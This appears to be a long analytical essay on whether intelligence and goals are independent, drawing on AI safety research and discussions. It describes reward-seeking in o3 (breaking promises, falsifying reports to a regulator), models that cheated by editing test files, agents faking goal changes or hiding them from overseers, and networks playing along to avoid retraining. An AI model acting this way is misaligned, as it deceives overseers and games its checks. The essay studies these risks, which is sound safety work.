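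If moral truths resemble mathematical ones, an agent could perhaps discover them without human help, as AlphaZero discovered the common chess openings. But AlphaZero found them because good openings win games, and training reinforced whatever won. Training wouldn't reinforce the discovery of a moral truth that made no difference to winning. Discovering some moral truths might also require experience. One reader of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* worried that a machine unable to feel pleasure or suffering wouldn't have access to the moral facts. The author answered that a superintelligence might work out that pleasure is good without feeling it, or might try to become conscious to find out. But an agent that cared only about winning would need some reason to investigate whether pleasure is good.

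The objection is therefore weakest for the agents in the self-play argument. It is more plausible for language models, which learn moral concepts from human text. The even-odds essay mentions GPT-4's ability to discuss morality as a hopeful sign, but as one commenter replied, GPT-4 learned from people. Its ability can't show that intelligence alone would lead an agent to the same moral ideas.

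## The objection that goals and abilities are formed together

If the process that makes a system capable also shapes its goals, the system could have decent goals without discovering any moral truths. Garfinkel's objection to the classic arguments for AI risk starts from this possibility. He accepts that an extremely capable agent with terrible goals could exist, but he rejects process orthogonality as a general rule. Process orthogonality is the assumption that developers give a system its abilities and its goals by separate processes.

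A thermostat is the simplest of his examples. Loosely speaking, it has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. The mechanism that turns on the heating when the room gets cold accounts for both this goal and the thermostat's ability to achieve it, so engineers don't build a competent thermostat first and give it the goal later. The owner can turn the dial from 21 degrees to 18, but no setting will make the thermostat control humidity. Deep Blue is a more complicated example, since its knowledge of chess would have been little help at suicide chess.

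A network trained by reward starts with neither ability nor goals, and its early actions are nearly random. As training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward, the network becomes more skilful and begins to look more purposeful. Similarly, apes evolved intelligence over the same generations as the motives it served, such as hunger and affection for their children.

### A robot that nobody would buy

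Garfinkel draws a practical conclusion from this, using the example of a house-cleaning robot. Suppose developers train the robot in simulation but can't work out how to write a reward for everything a good cleaner does, so they reward it for reducing the number of dust particles. This reward leaves out the tidy house and undamaged belongings that people also want. The robot might learn to throw rugs out of the window and rip the covers off the sofa.

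Garfinkel thinks the more natural conclusion is that there will be no highly capable house-cleaning robots until researchers learn to give them better goals. Nobody would deploy the dust-minimizer, because its faults would be obvious the first time it cleaned a simulated living room. The company developing it would have nothing to sell until it solved the problem, which would give it a commercial reason to pay for the research. If abilities and goals came from separate processes, one might instead expect engineers to keep making such robots more powerful while the work on goals fell behind, until the world was full of destructive dust-minimizers.

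The dust-minimizer can be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, since it may be excellent at planning how to get rid of dust. The example therefore shows that bad goals limit a system's usefulness, but not that they limit its intelligence. Limited usefulness still has a large effect on what people build, since a company is unlikely to use ten times as much computing power to build a more capable version of a machine that destroys sofas.

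Garfinkel grants that this reasoning has exceptions, such as a system whose goals are nearly right. A robot that spared the furniture but treated any coat on the floor as rubbish would probably still sell, because it would work well almost all of the time and its buyers would lose only a few coats. The makers of a much more powerful system might release it because it also worked well almost all of the time, but an equally small error in its goals could do serious damage.

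Developers may also be unable to judge the behaviour. The robot example relies on the failure being visible before deployment, as it is when a sofa is in pieces. It is much harder to see whether a long-term economic plan is sound, and a plan that only looks sound might be just as easy to sell.

Finally, some people, such as a criminal who wants money or an army that wants a target destroyed, might be satisfied with an agent that pursues a narrow goal whatever the side effects. Garfinkel's argument is about what careful developers would release, so it gives little reassurance about people who are happy with the dust-minimizer as it is.

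### What it costs to keep goals separate

The 2023 blog post *orthogonality is expensive* gives an engineering reason to expect goals and abilities to be entangled. It starts with an agent like the one built from the expected-value formula. Engineers could replace that agent's reward function without changing its planner or its world model, which predicts the results of each action.

Such an agent needs a great deal of computing because it plans afresh before every move. Developers therefore often train a network to output good actions, or estimates of future reward, in a single pass. This takes much less computing, but what the network learns depends on the reward, and a policy that is excellent for one reward may be terrible for another.

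The world model can become specialised too. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for fetching boxes by size, regardless of colour. A network trained only on this reward may not learn to represent colour. If the owner later wants only the red boxes, changing the reward won't be enough, because the robot must first learn to tell red from blue. To be ready for any goal, it would have to learn and store a vast amount of information that its present goal doesn't need.

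The post concludes that fully separating goals from abilities is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that there is no reason to expect it by default or to aim for it. How much efficiency very capable systems lose for added flexibility might even determine whether the future contains a few general AI systems or many specialised ones.

One critic in the discussion objected that the post's opening paragraph misrepresented the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. The post is about whether a single agent could switch between goals while running. This differs from whether an agent could be designed with any given goal, since a paperclip maximizer that could never learn to want thumbtacks would still be a paperclip maximizer. The author had explained the difference in a footnote, moved the explanation into the main text after another reader complained,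 and said that the ability to switch goals needed another name, perhaps "well factoredness".

The post doesn't much weaken the strong form of the thesis either. A specialised paperclip maker saves computing power by ignoring what is irrelevant to paperclips, just as a specialised nurse does by ignoring what is irrelevant to patients. Unless one goal allows much larger savings than the other, both agents can run on little computing power. The post does weaken the case for process orthogonality, because the savings come from building the ability around the goal.

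One commenter drew the more worrying lesson that goals are easy to instil when they are close to what a system does in training, and hard to instil when they are distant from it. An agent trained to play games would be easy to align with seeking power and hard to align with banter, while the opposite would be true of a chatbot. The commenter thought alignment was easy at the time because developers were mostly building chatbots, and would get harder once they used reinforcement learning to build agents that plan over long periods.

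Another commenter suggested that language models can pursue any goal that a person in their training data might plausibly have, and that some of this flexibility probably survives later reinforcement learning. That would make a language model easier to redirect than a game-playing network, but mostly towards goals that people already recognise.

### Intelligence that depends on values

Francis Heylighen goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that intelligence couldn't work in the real world without values to guide it. He begins with what he calls vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it kills the organism. For example, an animal that bites into a bitter berry spits it out. The unpleasant taste is an evaluation that also works as a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Similarly, animals' eyes are drawn to dangers and opportunities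 from the start, rather than after they have built a neutral picture of their surroundings and decided what matters.

Without some filter of this kind, an agent faces what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is that it can't examine everything that might be relevant. Heylighen uses chess to show how quickly the possibilities multiply. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and about 60 turns, there are

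30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world is far less restricted than chess. A paperclip maximizer that set out to eliminate every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and then how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal would keep out termites but introduce rust. Heylighen concludes that an agent obsessed with one goal would be overwhelmed, and that the many conflicting values of humans and animals are a source of strength.

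He is probably right that an intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant, but the chess example counts against his conclusion about single goals. AlphaZero faced all those possible games and beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. Its network had learned which moves deserved attention, and the only value guiding that learning was the result of the game. A paperclip maximizer would also need to pick out what is relevant, but only to making paperclips, and his argument doesn't show that this must include human welfare. Chess has fixed rules, though, so a single goal might not be enough for an agent to learn what is relevant in the open world.

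Heylighen's argument is stronger for language models. They generate each word partly by how plausible it is as a continuation, and plausibility reflects the values of the people who wrote the training text. A model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production might propose new materials and machinery. Heylighen sees zero probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary writing would make this seem a sensible next step. He doesn't think this solves alignment, since a model might still take unethical steps to help its user, such as looking for material to blackmail the user's boss.

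This reasoning applies to steps that a model takes because they are plausible. Training by reward also favours steps because they work. A plan that no author would have written could then become likely if it repeatedly earned a high score. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

### Why entanglement is bad news for self-play

If the process that builds an agent's abilities also forms its goals, those goals depend on what goes into the process. Human text contains a great deal about what people value, but a network trained by competing against copies of itself is exposed only to what the rules and scoring include. The fact that its goals and abilities formed together is therefore no reason to expect it to be kind. Its goals would probably reflect winning, or whatever else in its training reliably came with reward.

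Such goals would not be arbitrary. If hide-and-seek agents cared about anything, one might expect them to care about staying out of sight or controlling the ramps, not about making paperclips. This undermines the picture of AI development as a random draw from all possible goals. It also makes the argument that self-play is risky less dependent on that picture. Someone can predict that an agent will have goals of a certain kind, and that those goals will leave out human welfare, without a view on how many other goals are possible.

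Heylighen's biological examples support the same conclusion. An animal's intelligence is laden with values, but they are the values that helped its own ancestors survive, so a wolf's sense of what is relevant doesn't benefit the sheep. He argues that language models lack such drives because training selects them for being useful to others. Training only on contests would not select for this.

Garfinkel's house-cleaning example also applies less well to an agent trained through self-play in games. Cleaning a house well includes leaving the sofa alone, so developers can't build a good cleaner without making progress on its goals. In chess, by contrast, nobody has unstated wishes about how a program should win. The score covers everything that counts as playing well, so developers can make the program superhuman without learning anything about how to specify human goals. The commercial pressure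 that Garfinkel describes would start only when someone tried to use the agent outside its games. If self-play had already given it broad abilities, it would then be a very capable agent with goals that nobody had tried to correct.

If goals and abilities are entangled, an agent's goals could also be harder to correct. If process orthogonality is false of self-play, a company may be unable to swap the agent's goals while keeping its abilities, and may have to retrain much of what made the agent valuable. Garfinkel's objection is reassuring where developers develop an agent's abilities by training it on human goals, but the same reasoning makes self-play without human data look worse.

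### What training has instilled so far

CoinRun is an early example of training producing a goal that nobody wanted. The agents learned to run to the right because the coin was always there during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a medical system that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture, which in its data was a useful clue to who was ill. Someone who had examined the training data closely might have predicted either error. The CoinRun agents learned without any human text, so they resemble self-play agents more than language models do. But they acted only in a small video game, so their behaviour can't show whether an agent with much broader abilities would have goals that extend to the world outside.

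Language models can go wrong in ways that a CoinRun agent can't, because they learn many more kinds of behaviour from human text. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers on narrow subjects. The model also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to playing a badly behaved character. Because the grader had rewarded answers only for being wrong, the malice probably came from what the model already knew about the kind of character who gives wrong answers.

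The effect of a reward seems to depend on whether the model thinks it is breaking the rules. According to Højmark and colleagues, other experiments have found that rewarding a model for cheating makes it misbehave more elsewhere, and that researchers can partly prevent this with prompts that present the cheating as intended. An agent trained only on games would have no characters to imitate and perhaps no idea of what it means to cheat, so emergent misalignment of this kind is weak evidence of what it would become.

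The experiment on o3 gives more direct evidence that reward can shape what a model pursues. Its design had to overcome a problem the researchers call belief transfer. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions and be trying to please them. In preliminary trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read invented documents about European law and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

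The researchers therefore put two parties in conflict. In one set of documents, the grader *G* preferred a feature *f* and another party *D* preferred the alternative. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If *R* is how often the model's code has the feature, the measure is

grader gap = *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* opposes it) − *R*(*G* opposes *f*, *D* prefers it)

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's. The other party was either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The preferences concerned comprehensions, the type of quotation mark and the way a program handles errors, all matters of style with no right answer. Each set had about 9,200 documents, roughly 4,600 on each party's preference, in forms such as company memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described each party's preference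 but never how an AI responded, so the model couldn't copy behaviour from them.

Højmark's group made 36 retrained copies of each of four versions of o3 from the same training run, and gave them 14 kinds of coding task. From the earliest version to the latest, the average gap grew whenever the conflict involved the grader. It stayed flat or changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and the leadership. So the model had not just become more willing to follow whatever it read. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

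The comparison of gaps uses odds instead of percentages because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. In the promise-breaking test, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the early version of o3 would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late version by about 68. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap for the early version and a much larger one for the late version.

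The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to modify, and trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three copies. On the other three kinds of task, it worked for two copies, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that training instilled the new tendency less thoroughly in this copy, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

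These copies are also a small test of process orthogonality in language models. A modest amount of extra training changed whom the model tried to please, and it could still write working programs. So Garfinkel's objection is weaker when developers make only minor changes to a model that already has broad abilities. But one copy was difficult to make loyal to users, which suggests that earlier training can make some goals harder to instil than others.

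Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a tougher check. It had trained both with reinforcement learning to solve programming problems, and both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their programs. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the lesson less deeply. The documents in the experiment never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

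Training that made o3 better at its tasks also made it more inclined to do what it thought the grader would reward, even when users or developers wanted something else. This is roughly what entanglement predicts. In one test, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. It answered 4 because a stray line in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. Nobody chose this tendency as a goal, but it is easy to explain, since satisfying the grader earns reward in almost every task.

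The evidence comes from one training run, which left out the safety training that a released model receives, and mostly from short programming tasks. The tendency might be stronger or weaker in long projects where a model works alone for days. The method also requires retraining the model on false documents, which could change it in other ways, although the researchers found no alternative explanation that accounted well for the trend.

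A model has to know that graders exist before it can deliberately try to please one. Language models can learn this from text, but AlphaZero, which trains by self-play, can't learn it at all. An agent trained without human text would have to discover its grader through experience before it could become a reward-seeker in this sense. It could acquire a goal like "move right" much sooner.

### How variety might change what agents learn

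Developers usually train language models on many tasks together, and the range of tasks may affect which goals emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

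A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts for 10,000 attempts, and a strategy's weight grows by 0.1% each time it helps. At the start, a trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 times the weight of a general strategy that works in all of them. If there are two environments, the trick helps in 5,000 attempts and its weight grows by a factor of about 148. The general strategy helps every time and its weight grows by a factor of about 22,000, but the trick still has more weight at the end. If there are ten environments, the trick helps in only 1,000 attempts and its weight grows by a factor of 2.7, so the general strategy ends up with much more weight.

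*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from an earlier and simpler model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are varied enough. Each time the initial probability of reward-seeking falls by a given factor, the variety of tasks has to rise by a roughly constant factor for it to still dominate.

Variety reduces some other failures. In CoinRun, moving the coin around in a few levels made agents much more likely to pursue it, because running right no longer worked every time. But more tasks won't expose a model that seeks the grader's approval and correctly works out what each grader wants. Developers who respond to every failure by adding tasks might therefore remove many narrow, clumsy goals and leave a more general one.

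Even then, they might not know exactly which goal they had. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against focusing only on models that want a high reward for their current task, because several similar motivations are about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted only a high score today might have little reason to plan for next month, whereas one that wanted its tendencies to survive further training would have a reason to. So even if training makes the general kind of goal predictable, the specific goal could still carry risks that nobody expected.

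The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the properties a model already has. One theme of Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* is that tendencies that are common at the outset get more chances to earn reward, and so become more common still. If a language model begins with a strong habit of honesty, and honesty earns reward often enough, the habit may grow instead of fading. This gives developers some hope of keeping the good character that models absorb from human text, though Byrnes expects that character to fade under heavy reinforcement.

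An agent that began with random parameters would have no such habits to build on. It would also have almost no tendency to think about graders, so reward-seeking would start out much weaker than it does in a language model. Training across thousands of games could in theory close this gap, but only if the agent sometimes tried reward-seeking by chance, since training can't strengthen a strategy that the agent never tries. Other general strategies, such as exploring first or securing whatever resources a game offers, would be much easier to discover. We can't tell from these experiments and toy models whether such strategies would remain means to winning or become goals in their own right, as collecting keys apparently did for the agent that opened chests.

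## The objection that efficiency and competition favour some goals

Training shapes the goals that agents start with, but some of those goals may not last. A goal could take more computing power to pursue, make an agent easier to exploit, or distract it from beating its rivals. Capable agents would then cluster around a few goals, even if every other combination of capability and goal remained possible. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis would still be true. The strong form would be false if an odd goal made an agent less efficient, and the no-correlation reading would be false if the most capable agents tended to want the same things.

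### Goals that cost more to have

In the discussion under the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano describes three ways this could happen. He offers them only as examples, because he thinks the main reason for doubt is that nobody yet understands how such agents would work.

Some processes inside a powerful agent might become better at spreading themselves than at serving the agent's overall goal, like company departments that grow by winning budget disputes. Keeping these processes working towards that goal would take constant effort. An agent that wanted only to spread its own influence could save some of this effort by letting its character drift towards whichever processes were spreading most successfully.

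An agent might also need fewer resources to pursue goals about its own inputs than goals about the world. Some useful algorithms may work by optimizing a signal that the agent receives, such as a reward. Redirecting such an algorithm towards paperclips or human happiness could use up a fixed share of the agent's resources, however powerful it became. An agent whose only goal was a high reading on its reward counter wouldn't need this redirection.

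Christiano's third example concerns how much of an agent must reflect its goal. Taken literally, the thesis seems to require very large computations that are mostly independent of the goal. Perhaps this is impossible, and even medium-sized parts of an agent must reflect the goal. If they must, more complicated goals would need more space, because an agent that devoted only a billionth of its storage and internal communication to its goal would have mostly small parts that could not take the goal into account. The agent could instead store a short pointer to a complicated goal, such as "do what the letter in that envelope asks", but even the pointer might take more space than the simplest goal.

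Human values would do badly on all three counts, because they are complicated, concern the outside world and include much besides influence. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds that AIs and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and that simple goals are easier to coordinate around. A company can count paperclips, but it would struggle to measure whether it had improved people's lives.

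### How much a small handicap matters

Yudkowsky asked whether an agent with human values would be at much of a disadvantage if it were 95% as efficient as its rivals. Christiano answered with a toy model in which two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity depends partly on luck and follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. He assumed a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two thirds of projects would have between half and twice the typical productivity.

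The handicapped project wins if the logarithm of its productivity exceeds its rival's. On average, the difference between the two logarithms is ln 0.95, or −0.051. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.693, and the difference between two independent ones has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.980. So the chance of winning is

Φ(ln 0.95 / (√2 × ln 2)) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.48

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations from the mean. A 5% handicap therefore lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. With a 50% handicap, the same calculation gives Φ(−1/√2), or about 24%.

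Christiano noted that a handicap matters more when there are more competitors, or when the race lasts long enough for luck to average out. Extending his model shows how much more:

| Race | No handicap | 5% handicap | 50% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 50% | 48% | 24% |
| Nine equal rivals | 10% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| One rival, with luck averaged over 100 independent periods | 50% | 30% | Almost zero |

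He called the loss from a 5% handicap "regrettable but far from catastrophic" and guessed that, given his other views, it might be tenths of a percent. He worried more that people would underestimate the handicap, for example by assuming one approach to AI was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001%.

His model also describes a race that ends, and a handicap does much more damage when competition never ends. Suppose two populations of AIs start out equal, and in each round one doubles while the other, with its 5% handicap, grows by a factor of 1.9. After 100 rounds, the slower population makes up about 0.6% of the total. A small inefficiency might therefore matter little to an agent that could win once and then stop competing, but it could eventually eliminate an agent that had to keep competing.

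### When an agent has reason to change its goals

Competition could also lead an agent to change its own goals. Agents usually have a reason to protect their final goals, as Gandhi does when he refuses the murder pill, but Bostrom lists four exceptions:

- **Signalling.** If others can see an agent's goals, it may do better with goals that make them trust it. It might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let its partners verify the change.
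- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might want to become compassionate, for example. Bostrom compares people who decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake although they don't yet.
- **Storage costs.** An agent may delete part of its goal if that part is expensive to keep and unlikely to matter.

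The last exception arises when storing part of a goal uses more resources than that part is expected to be worth. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a special rule about gold paperclips, and storing the rule uses resources that could make 1,000 ordinary ones. If the rule has a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and would then be worth 100 million ordinary paperclips, its expected value is only 100 ordinary paperclips, so the agent should delete it.

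*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* develops the exception about signalling. Olle Häggström, who defended the thesis against Müller and Cannon, wrote the paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy. They argue that an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its present goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its goal.

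In one of their examples, an AI promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Suppose her help would gain the AI 10 paperclips and giving the reward would leave it with 3 fewer. Once she has helped, the AI would do better by keeping the reward. Alice expects this, so she doesn't help. But if she can see that the AI has given itself a strong enough aversion to breaking promises, she helps, and the AI gains 7 paperclips instead of none.

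This doesn't mean that an AI would make itself completely honest. Miller's group imagines an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce a strong castle but stay silent about a weak one, and attackers will understand the silence and destroy the castle. If everyone knows that it can lie, attackers learn nothing and only raid the fields. If losing the castle counts as a loss of 10 and a raid as a loss of 2, the honest AI loses 5 on average and the AI that can lie loses 2. An AI might also choose stranger goals. A paperclip maximizer that expected to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would make them to hurt it.

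Extreme competition could displace nearly all of an agent's original goal. In an example from a game theory class, a starving city asks Lord Voldemort for help. He offers to remove the need to eat from the 70% of residents who injure themselves most to prove how much they want it. Everyone who wants to live has to avoid being among the least injured 30%, so competition drives nearly everyone close to death. Similarly, suppose that many AIs barely have enough resources to survive, all have the same technology, and don't agree to limit their competition. If an AI gains resources by giving a share *p* of its goal to influencing others, each AI has to match the others' increases in *p*. In the end *p* approaches 1, and the AIs may all have almost the same goal.

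Agents' goals might not converge completely. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, the two kinds could coexist. A former paperclip maximizer might also keep a little of its old goal, because it could have made itself refuse any change that would reduce the expected number of paperclips.

These examples count only against what the authors call the strong thesis, which covers every environment and differs from Arbital's strong form. The authors also say that the full thesis applies to an agent so powerful that it doesn't need to care how others treat it.

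How far this process would go depends on how well agents could see one another's goals. An AI would rather fake a change to its goal, or hide a mechanism that later restored the old one, than change it permanently, and its partners would know this. Even researchers with full access to a system struggle to identify its goals, as the experiments on o3 showed.

### Would competition favour intelligence itself?

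Other writers argue that competition would change agents' goals whether or not the agents wanted it to. Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that every agent ultimately has only one goal, to exist. In Berglas's example, an error removes the paperclip goal from one of several superintelligent paperclip makers. That agent stops using resources to make paperclips, so it gradually displaces the others. Berglas compares an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stand for a long time but will never right itself once it falls.

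Commenters replied that natural selection needs time and many rounds of variation, which the first powerful AI might not go through. A paperclip maximizer would also have a reason to guard against such errors and to destroy rivals while they were young. Another commenter observed that selection produced humans, who have many goals that don't serve survival or reproduction. Berglas seems to confuse what selection favours with what the selected agent wants. IBM would have abandoned Deep Blue if it had played badly, but that didn't make Deep Blue want to exist.

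*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted online in April 2026, makes a more careful case. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. It argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete in rich environments, those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open have a lasting advantage. If all agents converged on one goal, it would be intelligence itself. The argument draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that drives that begin as means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, become ends in themselves.

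The essay's main reason is that a simple goal becomes inefficient to maintain. "Paperclip" is a human category, and an agent that came to understand the world in very different terms would have to keep translating it. A rival that directly valued capability could save the resources this would take. The essay also uses humans as an example. Evolution gave them a desire for status and an urge to explore, which have since led them to build rockets and study pure mathematics. On this view, it would be odd for a far greater intelligence to keep its original goal unchanged.

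Critics in the discussion said that the essay attacked a view nobody held. One pointed out that a central reason many researchers expect alignment to be hard is that it's difficult to keep a goal stable as an agent's understanding changes. Another argued that even the strong form concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, so it doesn't imply the "trivially false" idea that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition.

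This is mostly right as a defence of the strong form, but some people do hold the view. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people slide from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. Replying to critics, the selection essay's author quoted an online poll in which 14 of 16 people chose an answer like this when asked what the thesis implies. Such a small poll is weak evidence of how common the misreading is, but it shows that some people make it.

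Other replies were more damaging. The essay argues that an agent clever enough to take over the world couldn't, without contradiction, fail to notice that its goal is an accident of training. A critic answered that the agent could notice this and keep its goal anyway, just as people who know that evolution shaped their values still care about them. Someone else observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics, although it overturns their picture of matter. Another commenter replied that losing belief in God can change people's goals a great deal. Better understanding seems to change some goals much more than others, and it isn't obvious that the goal of making paperclips would be one of those it changes.

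Intelligence also uses resources. One commenter noted that ants are very successful without much of it, and that AIs able to copy themselves easily might do best as vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents. The author replied that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That seems true where the two compete directly, but it doesn't show that more intelligence is always worth the resources it uses. Selection would favour enough intelligence to win, and might remove any beyond that.

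The author worries most that an agent with a simple goal could win before any of these pressures took effect, and then suppress all competition. The essay argues that such an agent would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats. But the agent could use this intelligence to protect its paperclips without coming to value intelligence for its own sake.

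### Why this would be no comfort

If the essay is right, capable AIs would be less likely to want paperclips, but people would be no safer. An AI devoted to becoming more intelligent would want energy, materials and computers, and this goal would give it no reason to leave farmland or cities to humans. The author does not claim that people would be safe, and thinks such an AI might not care whether they survive.

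*Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) discusses Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which says roughly that agents with good values can copy whatever strategies other agents use. An agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. On this assumption, good values bring no special disadvantage.

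Carlsmith's main example of how this could fail is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would rather use the galaxy for paperclips, so it might agree with its rivals that nobody should burn galaxies. A locust-like agent has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn them. Good agents may have other disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or having to protect fragile human bodies.

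Competition can also favour good values. Millidge points out in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human kindness evolved under fierce competition. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't, and anger at cheats helps keep a group together. Competition also doesn't always produce uniformity. Many kinds of plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean and still coexist, partly because when one species becomes very common, others have more to gain by exploiting its weaknesses.

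But Millidge thinks that cooperative values evolve only when agents have roughly equal power, chances for everyone to gain, and enough repeated contact for reputations to matter. Their computing power must also be limited, since an agent that could calculate exactly when theft would pay might not need a general rule against stealing. A participant in the discussion of *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* argues that a sufficiently capable AI could cooperate or explore for strategic reasons without valuing friendship or curiosity at all. Even if AIs came to value cooperation with one another, people might be too weak by then to be useful partners.

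### What self-play selects

Self-play is also a form of competition, but it selects goals differently than competition between finished agents does. As in CoinRun, training can favour one goal over another only if the two goals lead to different play, or if one takes up capacity that the network could otherwise use to play better.

Three networks learning the same strategy game could have different goals. The first wants to win, and the second wants to control territory, which always helps to win this game. The third wants paperclips and has worked out that losing would lead training to change its goal. If all three make the same moves, they receive the same reward, but they might behave very differently if someone later put them in charge of a factory. Unlike AlphaZero, the third network would have to know that it was in training.

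Efficiency could break the tie. If the third network had to work out how each move would serve its paperclip goal, it would have less computing power left for the game. Even a small disadvantage could add up over millions of games, as it did for the slower-growing population of AIs. AlphaZero's training also penalises large parameters, which acts a little like Bostrom's storage cost on anything in the network that doesn't improve its play. But the burden might be tiny, because the network could work out once that winning serves its goal and from then on play to win.

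Playing against a copy also hides some handicaps. If both sides waste the same amount of thought on paperclips, neither gains an advantage. Training can remove the waste only if some variation in the network reduces it and improves play.

Self-play would therefore probably favour goals that lead to winning moves with little extra thought. These include winning itself and anything that reliably comes before it, such as territory, resources or safety from attack. This is close to Christiano's worry about agents that want only influence, though at first the influence would be over a game. Intelligence would have no special status, since training would strengthen it only as far as it helped the agent win within the available computing power.

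In chess or hide-and-seek, most of the pressures towards trustworthiness would be missing. Chess players can't make each other binding promises or reveal their code, so an agent would gain nothing by giving itself a dislike of cheating. Chess is also zero-sum, which rules out the mutual benefit that Millidge's conditions require. Hide-and-seek rewards cooperation within a team, but an agent that helped its teammates only to win would earn as much reward as one that cared about them.

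People also select among trained systems when they decide which to keep. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* suggested that if AI progressed very slowly and people deleted every system that tried to do something misaligned, this would create evolutionary pressure towards friendliness. The suggestion assumes that the AIs aren't deceptive, because people can delete a system only for behaviour they notice.
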